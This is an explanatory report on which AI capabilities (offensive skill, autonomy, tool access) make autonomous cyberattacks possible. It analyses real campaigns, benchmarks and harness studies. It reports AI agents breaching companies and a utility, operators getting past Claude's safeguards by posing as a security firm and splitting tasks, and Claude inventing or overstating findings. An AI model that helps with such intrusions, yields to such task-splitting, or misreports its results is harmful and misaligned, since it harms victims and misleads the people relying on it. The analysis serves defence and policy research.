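# AI-enabled cyberattacks: which capabilities make them possible and whether each can be restricted

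## How a cyberattack proceeds and where AI enters it

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, usually to steal information, destroy it or hold it for ransom. Attackers have long automated parts of the work with scanners that look for weak points, programs that guess passwords and kits of ready-made attack code, but a person still had to read the results and decide what to do next. AI systems can now make many of those decisions too. This raises the questions of which abilities an AI system must combine to carry out an attack largely by itself, and whether developers or governments can withhold any of those abilities from attackers without taking the rest away from everybody, including the people who defend networks.

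### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. The Cyber Kill Chain, a widely used model that *Enabling Cyber Security Education through Digital Twins and Generative AI* (2025) sets out, has seven stages. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) uses five. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a longer list called ATT&CK, which has 14 "tactics" and a set of known techniques under each. The lists differ mostly in how finely they divide the middle of the sequence.

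Tarn Valves is an invented company with 300 employees. It has a public website, a gateway staff use to log in from home, a few hundred laptops, a file server with engineering drawings and contracts, and a backup server.

An attacker first has to choose Tarn as a target. A spy might want its drawings of a valve used in submarines. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, would care more about whether the firm can pay and how long it can go without operating. Some attackers instead search the internet for one particular weak product and attack whoever is running it.

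The attacker next gathers information about the target, a step called reconnaissance. Tarn may notice nothing, because the attacker can learn a good deal from public sources without touching the company's machines. These sources include domain registration records and job advertisements, which tend to name the software a firm uses. Suppose the attacker learns this way which gateway product Tarn has and that Tarn is slow to update it.

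The attacker now needs a way in. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that somebody could use to do harm, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are separate tasks, and a person may be good at only one of them. If the gateway's maker has published a fix that Tarn has not installed, the attacker can start from the public description of the flaw, and perhaps from somebody else's exploit. A zero-day, which is a flaw the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, is harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair the flaw. (The definition in *zero day attack*, from the American standards agency NIST, is narrower and covers only previously unknown flaws.) Prompt updating would have protected Tarn from the published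 flaw, but it does not stop a zero-day. Some intrusions need no software flaw, because an employee types a password into a fake login page.

If the exploit works, the attacker has a foothold, which is control of one machine, the gateway. The gateway rarely holds anything valuable. The attacker installs software on it to keep the access and opens a channel for sending commands. These two steps are separate stages in the Kill Chain.

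From here on, credentials are often more useful to the attacker than flaws. Credentials are the usernames, passwords and other proofs of identity that people and programs use to log in. An attacker who steals an administrator's credentials from the gateway can log in to other machines as the administrator, without another exploit. Moving from one machine to others inside the same network is called lateral movement. At Tarn, the attacker might move from the gateway to an engineer's laptop and then to the file server, checking what each new machine can reach.

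At the file server, the spy copies the drawings to an outside machine (exfiltration) and tries to leave no trace. The gang, which wants to be noticed, may copy the files too, but it also encrypts the originals and any backups it has reached. ATT&CK classifies this encryption as "impact", which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* describes as interrupting, corrupting, disabling or destroying data or business processes.

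Real intrusions are less orderly than this. Attackers continue reconnaissance after they have a foothold, and if they hit a dead end on the laptop, they go back to look for another route. Much of the work also comes after the break-in. ATT&CK lists 11 techniques for initial access, compared with 34 for discovery (finding out what is on the network) and 47 for evading defences. These counts don't measure how long the work takes, but they suggest that an AI system that could only find flaws and write exploits would leave a good part of the job undone.

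The stages also differ in how much time, effort or knowledge they demand, which affects where help from AI matters. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers drew up typical attack chains from Google's records of incidents and from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most. If Tarn's attacker needs three weeks to get in and an afternoon to copy the files, copying faster makes almost no difference, but a system that finds the way in overnight may determine whether the attack happens at all.

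### What an AI agent consists of

The AI systems in question are built on large language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, including computer code, and that produces text in response to the text it is given. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine its output.

A model cannot access Tarn's network, or any other, by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the company behind a large platform for sharing models, explains that a model answers one prompt and stops, and retains nothing between calls. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools and runs it in a loop. The model and harness together make an agent. Many writers call the harness a "scaffold", but Hugging Face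 uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the part that runs the loop.

Suppose Tarn hires a penetration tester, someone who attacks a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points, and the tester uses an agent. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model's reply contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run, say, a network scanner on one address. The harness runs the scanner, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text to the model. The next reply may contain a call to a different tool or a corrected version of a call that failed. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. A harness can also set up further agents for subtasks and collect their results.

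This loop does not depend on the tester having permission, so an intruder could use the same agent and scanner. This is what people mean when they call the technology dual-use.

Connecting AI models to tools used to be awkward because each new data source or piece of software needed its own connecting code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presented an open standard for these connections in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (MCP). A developer wraps a database, browser or code repository in a small program called an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can then connect to it. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares MCP to USB-C, which replaced many different cables. The standard works the same way for a network scanner as for a calendar.

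The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send their requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Even if the tools run on the user's own computer, the provider can inspect every request and reply, refuse it or close the account. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers who do so can move their use of AI entirely offline, where nobody else can observe it.

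### Adviser, tool, operator

An attacker could use AI against Tarn in three quite different ways.

Sometimes the model only gives advice. A person asks a chatbot what an error message means or how a certain kind of gateway works, then does everything by hand. How much this helps depends heavily on the person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, describes an earlier RAND experiment in which 2025 chatbots gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking exercises. Agents later solved the same exercises with very little human help. The hard part seems to have been the typing, troubleshooting and judgement, which a person who only gets advice still has to do.

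AI may instead automate a single stage, with people handling the rest. The best-documented case is the search for vulnerabilities. Google's agent Big Sleep, for example, found a serious memory flaw in a widely used database engine. That was defensive work, but an attacker could use a similar system to find a flaw in Tarn's gateway, then carry out the rest of the intrusion in the ordinary way. Criminals also use AI to write malicious code. Automating one stage can matter a great deal if that stage is a bottleneck, but otherwise it matters very little.

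In the third role, AI runs most of the stages itself, while humans choose the target and step in for a few decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which, by the AI developer's estimate, the attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort. They also wrote, in February 2026, that nobody had yet reported a real attack that an AI system carried out from end to end. That statement is now out of date. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, mentions a swarm of agents that kept up an autonomous intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries.

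There is no sharp line between automating a stage of an attack and running the whole attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes six levels of autonomy for security work, modeled on the car industry's levels of self-driving, from no tools at all to full autonomy in every condition. A conventional vulnerability scanner sits low on this scale, however fast it works, because it follows patterns set in advance. An agent that reads an unexpected result and changes its plan sits higher. The paper treats the top level as an aspiration, but an agent that needs a human for ten minutes a day still lets one person run many intrusions at once.

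Autonomy in cyberattacks is best treated as a matter of degree. An "autonomous cyberattack" is one in which software chooses and carries out most of the steps and adapts to what it finds.

### Puzzles and ranges

Most of the evidence about what models can do comes from two kinds of test, and they measure different things.

Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, began as competitions and training for people. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and whoever finds and exploits the weakness can read it. A puzzle might require breaking a badly designed cipher or taking apart a program to see how it works. CTFs are cheap to run, easy to score and graded by difficulty. But each puzzle tests only one or a few skills, and the contestant, unlike Tarn's attacker, knows that there is a flaw to find.

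A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that an attacker must cross to reach something worth stealing. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists the steps an agent must combine there: reconnaissance, scanning for flaws, exploitation, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and lateral movement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built its own ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that public capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and hardly represented the monitoring on a real network. One AISI range, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), imitates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

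A chain of steps is much harder to complete than any single step, partly because the chances of failure compound. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, independently, and one failure ends the attempt, it will finish about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. Assuming that one failure ends the attempt is too harsh, since real agents can retry a step, but retrying helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong and know what to do about it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle separate tasks well but fail to put them in sequence, or cannot repair errors they caused. Such a model could get an excellent CTF score and still make no progress at Tarn.

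Both kinds of score measure an agent, which is a model and its harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point about tests in general. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders with better harnesses have drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown, so a low score may reflect only a poor harness.

Ranges can also overstate what an agent could do against a real company. The ones AISI used in April 2026 had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore would not say whether the model it had tested could attack a well-defended network. The missing defences matter more now because models have since completed both of AISI's first two ranges, according to AISI. In April, it planned to build hardened ranges with live monitoring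 and real-time responses to intrusions, so that an agent that sets off alarms would be caught.

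## The three components of an autonomous attack

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack real networks rather than ranges built for testing. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. MITRE ATT&CK more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". This is the espionage campaign that Bengio and colleagues cite.

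Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a short article published with a longer report of the same name, attributes the attack to three features of recent models: intelligence, agency and tools. It says each phase of the attack required all three. If so, an attacker who lost any one of them would have to go back to doing most of the work by hand.

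### Skill, autonomy and tool access

In Anthropic's list, "intelligence" includes a general ability to follow complex instructions and understand context, as well as specific skills useful for attacks, above all coding. Offensive skill is narrower. It is the knowledge and reasoning needed to find weaknesses in software and write code that uses them. This narrower concept is more useful for thinking about restrictions, because a developer might manage to make a model bad at writing exploits, but a model that can't follow complex instructions is of little use to anybody.

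Autonomy, which Anthropic calls "agency", is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, keeping track of progress and recovering from errors. It is a property of the whole agent, not just the model. Supervising an agent does not reduce its autonomy. If Tarn's penetration tester approves every exploit before the agent runs it, the agent is still just as able to continue alone.

Tool access is a model's ability to act on other software through tools such as a command line, a browser or a network scanner. It determines which actions are possible. An agent with excellent tools may still use them badly because it lacks skill or autonomy.

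### GTG-1002 phase by phase

Anthropic's full report divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people did nearly everything. The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built the "framework", the harness that ran Claude. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic describes the AI's direct involvement in this phase as minimal, so the claim about "each phase" does not hold for phase one.

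Reconnaissance required tools, autonomy and skill. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude used a browser and other tools to list the target's systems, sometimes cataloguing hundreds of services, and identified those that looked valuable or weak. It did this for several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. Without the tools, Claude could not have examined the systems at all. Without autonomy, a person would have had to direct each query, and without skill, Claude would have produced a long list with no indication of what mattered.

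Phase three, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, required the most offensive skill. In one example Anthropic describes, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it would work. An operator read the findings and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and began exploring the internal network. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

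Claude then collected credentials from the systems it had reached, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Most of these steps are simple, but there are many of them, so autonomy and tools probably mattered more here than skill. Operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

Claude had the most freedom in phase five, data collection. In one example it spent two to six hours logging in to a database, extracting account details and sorting the results by their value to a spy. An operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Sorting stolen data takes good reading comprehension but hardly any knowledge of hacking, so it counts as "intelligence" in Anthropic's sense but not as offensive skill. A model that knew nothing about exploits could have done much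 of it.

The same is true of phase six, documentation. Claude kept notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, so the operators could stop and resume days later or hand the work to a colleague. Anthropic thinks the operators also gave other teams lasting access to some victims' systems.

The claim that each phase required all three components is therefore too broad. Human teams have carried out all these phases without AI, so "required" can only mean that AI needed all three to do most of the work. That seems right from reconnaissance through lateral movement. In the last two phases, AI relied mostly on general intelligence for work that Anthropic's list might lead a reader to attribute to hacking ability.

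### How much the operators did

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign against a target. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude, managed by one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team.

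Anthropic inferred the percentage from the operation's pace, volume of requests and pattern of activity. It covers only tactical work and leaves out building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described as the hardest part of the whole system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. It also isn't a share of time. In the exploit example, the operator's share of the time is between 1% and 14%, depending on which values from the two ranges are combined. Graham's estimate is probably more informative: one person could do what used to take about ten, once somebody had put in a good deal of engineering.

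The operators gave approval before Claude used an exploit, before it used stolen credentials to move through a network, and before it took data out. It is less clear why they stepped in at these points. They may have been cautious, since a clumsy move can expose a spying operation. But Claude's work also needed checking, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

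Tool access seems to have been the easiest of the three components for the group. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that penetration testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. MCP servers connected Claude to these tools, to a browser and to remote machines set up for penetration testing. The group put most of its own engineering work into these connections. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

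### What outside researchers doubted

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had made too much of the case. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their network. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. Everyone else still has to rely largely on Anthropic's word.

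Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everybody else got stonewalling and nonsense. This partly misreads the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work AI did, not how often it succeeded. Claude also produced nonsense for GTG-1002, and most of the attempted break-ins failed.

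Ars Technica questioned how useful automation is if so few attacks succeed. It reported that many researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a long-established kit of ready-made attack code that is useful but did not make hackers much more capable. How useful the automation is depends on what a failed attempt costs, which Anthropic did not report.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, or how reliable Claude's output was. This objection is the hardest to dismiss, and Anthropic's two timed examples don't settle it because they describe sequences that worked.

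Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a model whose American developer watches for misuse, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because American technology was the best available. But he had an interest in saying so, because he was also urging Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and credited those restrictions with the American lead.

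Klein conceded much of the sceptics' case and told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". People built the framework and reviewed Claude's output between stages, and the tools were ordinary. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much it matters that software did the rest of the work.

### A worm, a chatbot and a scanner

It helps to try the three definitions on some simpler cases.

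A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers and encrypted their files. It needed no operator, because each infected machine scanned for others with the same Windows flaw and copied the worm to them. In the everyday sense, WannaCry was more autonomous than GTG-1002's agents, which repeatedly stopped for approval. But it had only one exploit, which people had written beforehand. If Tarn had installed the Windows update that closed the flaw, the exploit would have failed and the worm would have had no alternative. Because WannaCry could not recover from an error, it had very little autonomy in the sense used here.

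A chatbot that knew everything about Tarn's gateway but had no tools could only advise. According to Klein, much of the misuse that Anthropic saw in March 2025 looked like this, with people copying and pasting from a chatbot as they tried to build malware or phishing lures. A person who pastes every command and result back and forth does the job of a tool connection, but more slowly. If the model also decides what to try next, the person contributes labour but very little judgement.

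A vulnerability scanner, by contrast, can contact every machine at Tarn, but it only follows preset patterns. A person still has to work out that one minor-looking entry in its results leads to the engineering drawings. Metasploit is more powerful because it contains working exploits, but a person normally picks one and adjusts it to the target.

None of the three can independently work out how to attack a system its makers did not anticipate, and then carry out the attack. AI mainly adds this ability to adapt to an unfamiliar target, for which attackers previously needed human experts.

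The best evidence of it comes from a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. In February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an unknown attacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that the attacker had broken into the utility's office network in January and set Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the equipment that monitors and controls the water system. Nobody had told it to look for industrial equipment, and the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of the subject, but Claude recognised what the server was for and judged it an important target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords.

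None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control equipment. So the case shows adaptation in recognising a target and planning an approach, but it doesn't show that the approach was good enough. The same files contain a 17,000-line attack program that Claude wrote from publicly known techniques and kept revising as parts of it failed. Dragos concluded that this cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

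The wider campaign is more contested. Gambit reported thefts from several Mexican government bodies, but the tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Dragos' findings about the utility are based on the recovered files, which makes them easier to trust than an account that only the model's developer can check.

### Attacks in 2026

Human involvement has shrunk since GTG-1002, at least in the most automated attacks. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, that hackers were using and had carelessly left exposed. This let Fagerland watch them work. In the clearest example, a Chinese-speaking hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, a few sentences at most, and directed them to attack e-commerce websites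 in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters report from October 2026. They appeared to run on Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In total, the agents used around $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per successful break-in.

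Ars Technica asked about low success rates. The agents here broke into only about one site in twelve, but an attempt cost roughly $4, so the failures hardly mattered. The agents could also change their approach. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and reported breaking in through it after hours of trial and error.

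This is better evidence than Anthropic could offer in 2025, because Fagerland watched the agents at work, Reuters identified victims independently from the hacker's records, and some of the companies acknowledged an incident. The damage is much less certain. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information. Getting into a website is also only an early stage of the kind of intrusion Tarn would fear most.

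Google described another case in November. Otto (2026) makes the strongest claim in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, but Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* gives narrower details. On an exposed server, Google found a system called exploit_agent that compared software before and after a security update, worked out what flaw the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human intervention. The evidence for the stages after the break-in is a set of scripts on the server that could have supported them. Whether this was the "first" such attack depends on how many stages have to run without people, and Fagerland had described whole intrusions without human intervention a month earlier.

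However, Google found that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to spot, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). A spy who wants to stay in Tarn's network for a year might therefore still prefer a careful human, or at least a closely supervised agent.

Other attackers have kept people much more involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the degree of human involvement varied. Some people used Claude only as an engineering assistant. A Russian espionage group had agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it, but a human still made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. In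 one breach of a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers and, in about 34 hours, collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations.

The Anthropic cases also suggest that, although models may still invent findings, attackers no longer need a person to catch every one. One group had its agents' findings retested to see whether they gave working access before adding them to a report. Another told its agents to supply evidence and ran new exploits against copies of the target product in a laboratory. Software can test whether a password opens an account, for example, so it can do much of the checking that GTG-1002's operators did themselves.

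It is hard to say how common the most automated attacks are, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and sees only the use of its own models, while Fagerland and Google found people who had left their systems exposed. The security company TrendAI investigated three operations, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. In one, 44 agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses. In the other two, human operators used AI mainly to speed up planning and write tools.

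Anthropic found that even in the more autonomous operations, people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from stolen data. It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. Autonomy lets one person attack more victims at lower cost, but a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises Anthropic investigated.

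## How the components combine and replace one another

Skill, autonomy and tool access all affect an agent's odds of succeeding at each step of an intrusion. Because the chances of failure compound across steps, small changes in those odds have large effects on the whole attack. A model's performance on individual tasks can therefore improve gradually while its success rate on complete attacks stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

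### The arithmetic of long attacks

If an agent completes each of n steps independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. The middle column below extends the earlier 32-step example to other success rates. In the right-hand column, the agent can retry each failed step once.

| Success at one step | Whole attack, no retries | Whole attack, one retry per step |
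|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

If a developer halved its model's error rate every year, from 20% per step to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%, success at single steps would rise from 80% to 97.5%, which would look like steady progress. Without retries, success at the whole attack would rise from 0.08% to 3%, 19% and then 44%. A tester who made ten attempts a year would most likely see no successes in the first two years, about two in the third, and four or five in the fourth.

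The retry column shows how much recovering from errors helps. If each try succeeds 80% of the time, a step with one retry fails only when both tries fail, which happens 4% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 96% raises the whole attack's chance of success from almost zero to 27%. The agent needs only about 20% more tries per step to do this. If it instead restarted the whole attack after every failure, it would need about 400 fresh starts to have the same 27% chance of one success.

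Both columns rest on assumptions that don't hold in real attacks. For example, steps differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 10% of the time at the last one, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar gateway, its overall chance of success is about 7%. Its average per step is 96%, which would give an overall chance of 29% if all 32 steps were equally difficult. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise the overall chance only from 7% to 10%, so a high average can hide a single step that largely determines whether the attack succeeds.

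Failures are also correlated. An agent that misunderstands Tarn's gateway will probably misunderstand it on the second try too, so the figures in the retry column are too high. But correlation can also make the figures in the middle column too low. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of all networks and 91% right on the other half. The average is 95%, but the agent completes about 39% of the attacks, twice what the table gives, because its failures are concentrated on the networks it handles less well.

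An attacker may also have several routes to a target. If Tarn had three unrelated ways in, each with a 19% chance of leading to the drawings, an agent that tried all three would succeed 48% of the time. Trying all three again requires autonomy, because the agent would have to recognise each dead end and go back.

### Evidence from longer tasks

The research organisation METR has tested models on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and timed how long people take to do the same tasks. It summarises each model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

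Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the probability. This is the chain model without the need to divide a task into separate steps. Ord thought the fit to METR's data suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

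A constant failure rate fit the data only roughly. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

Ord changed position in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and it fell for every AI model. If the rate fell as it typically did in Hamilton's results, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a half-life, which assumes a constant failure rate. But it would complete only 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84% under a half-life.

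Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves can't support the conclusion that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if an agent's failure rate never changes within a task, it fails the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are increasingly the easy ones, and the failure rate across all tasks appears to fall. Ord's original essay had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proved that even a failure rate that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

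If an agent passes half of all two-hour tasks, it may have an even chance at each one, or it may always pass one half and always fail the other. Running each task once can't distinguish these cases. With two runs, the agent passes both times on a quarter of the tasks in the first case and on half in the second. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated runs at one of METR's tasks all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

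Zhao then used the repeated runs to test whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. For the five frontier models in an earlier release of METR's data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate, but only under several assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. An apparent rise within tasks could also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. So nobody yet knows how an agent's reliability changes over a long task.

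For attacks, the agreement between repeated runs of a task may matter more than the shape of the curve. METR's tasks are not intrusions, but if the same pattern holds for intrusions, an agent that has failed against Tarn will probably fail again, and the attacker would do better to try another company. Switching targets works for a criminal who will take whichever of 1,200 shops is easy to break into, but not for a spy who needs Tarn's drawings.

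### Keeping track of an attack

Irregular's tests come closer to real intrusions. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed frontier models solved their first scenarios a few months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* then reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the first open-weight model in its tests to achieve a verified solve.

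GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but solved none of the scenarios. Kimi K3's improvement over it seems to come from greater reliability in long sessions. Kimi K3 more consistently kept track of what it had gained, interpreted tool output correctly, recovered from failed approaches and turned partial findings into confirmed results. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models also has more to do with reliability over long operations than with basic security knowledge.

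The chain model would predict a jump from zero after months of progress on shorter tasks. But a single difficult step holding the models back would produce the same pattern, and a score of 0% can't distinguish the two. Even with recovery, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets.

### Putting the skill into the harness

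A harness can supply much of the skill that has so far had to come from the model. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found this when they built a system for attacking simulated networks (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Incalmo*). They began by giving leading models a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. In the runs they analysed most closely, 47% to 90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to a successful attack, and the relevant ones often got the details wrong. The record of each model's work also filled up with clutter, such as more than 30,000 characters of file paths from one command.

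Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, or copy data out. Ordinary programs, written in advance, then carry out the task. Other parts of the harness keep a database of what the agent has discovered and work out which machines it could reach next. For example, the model might decide to move from a laptop to a file server, and a program that already contains the right exploit would carry out the move.

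With this harness, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important asset in 37 of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, compared with 3 of 40 when it had a plain command line. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The choice of model made much less difference. When ten models, some of them small and cheap, were tested on a subset of ten networks, each succeeded in six to nine.

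Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the harness. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, no model succeeded on any of the ten networks, even though all of them still had the database and the route-finder. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all the tasks as well as plan them, it failed on all three networks tested. Most of the technical skill was evidently in the programs, but programs alone were not enough. MITRE's Caldera, a conventional attack simulator with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, could not complete the attacks either.

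These networks were easier targets than most companies because they had no defenders and the attacks used only known flaws. The study also used a generous measure of success, counting a network if Incalmo captured one asset in any of five trials. Incalmo captured everything of value in only 9 of the 40 networks. Anthropic, summarizing an earlier version of the study, added that the researchers had built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind and that attacking real networks would require new ones.

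A more capable model can also take over work from the harness. In January 2026, Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo. With standard tools alone, it searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without finding the targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also using only standard tools, recognised the vulnerable software, recalled the flaw and wrote a working exploit. It completed the attack in two of five trials. On five of the nine ranges in Anthropic's tests, however, it still couldn't make meaningful progress without the specialised toolkit. These results are evidence that a model can take over work from the harness, but they are weaker evidence of how much help current models need, because models have advanced a good deal since then.

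### A very small model and a very large search

A test by Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), reported in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, suggests how far a harness can compensate for a weak model. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop; Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws. The full system combined several copies of the model with a search for suspicious code patterns, handcrafted inputs designed to crash the program, and a tool that detected and classified the crashes. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

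Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handcrafted parts. The model had to generate its own inputs, and none of them triggered any of the nine flaws. The model identified the right line of code for two flaws and the correct type for only one.

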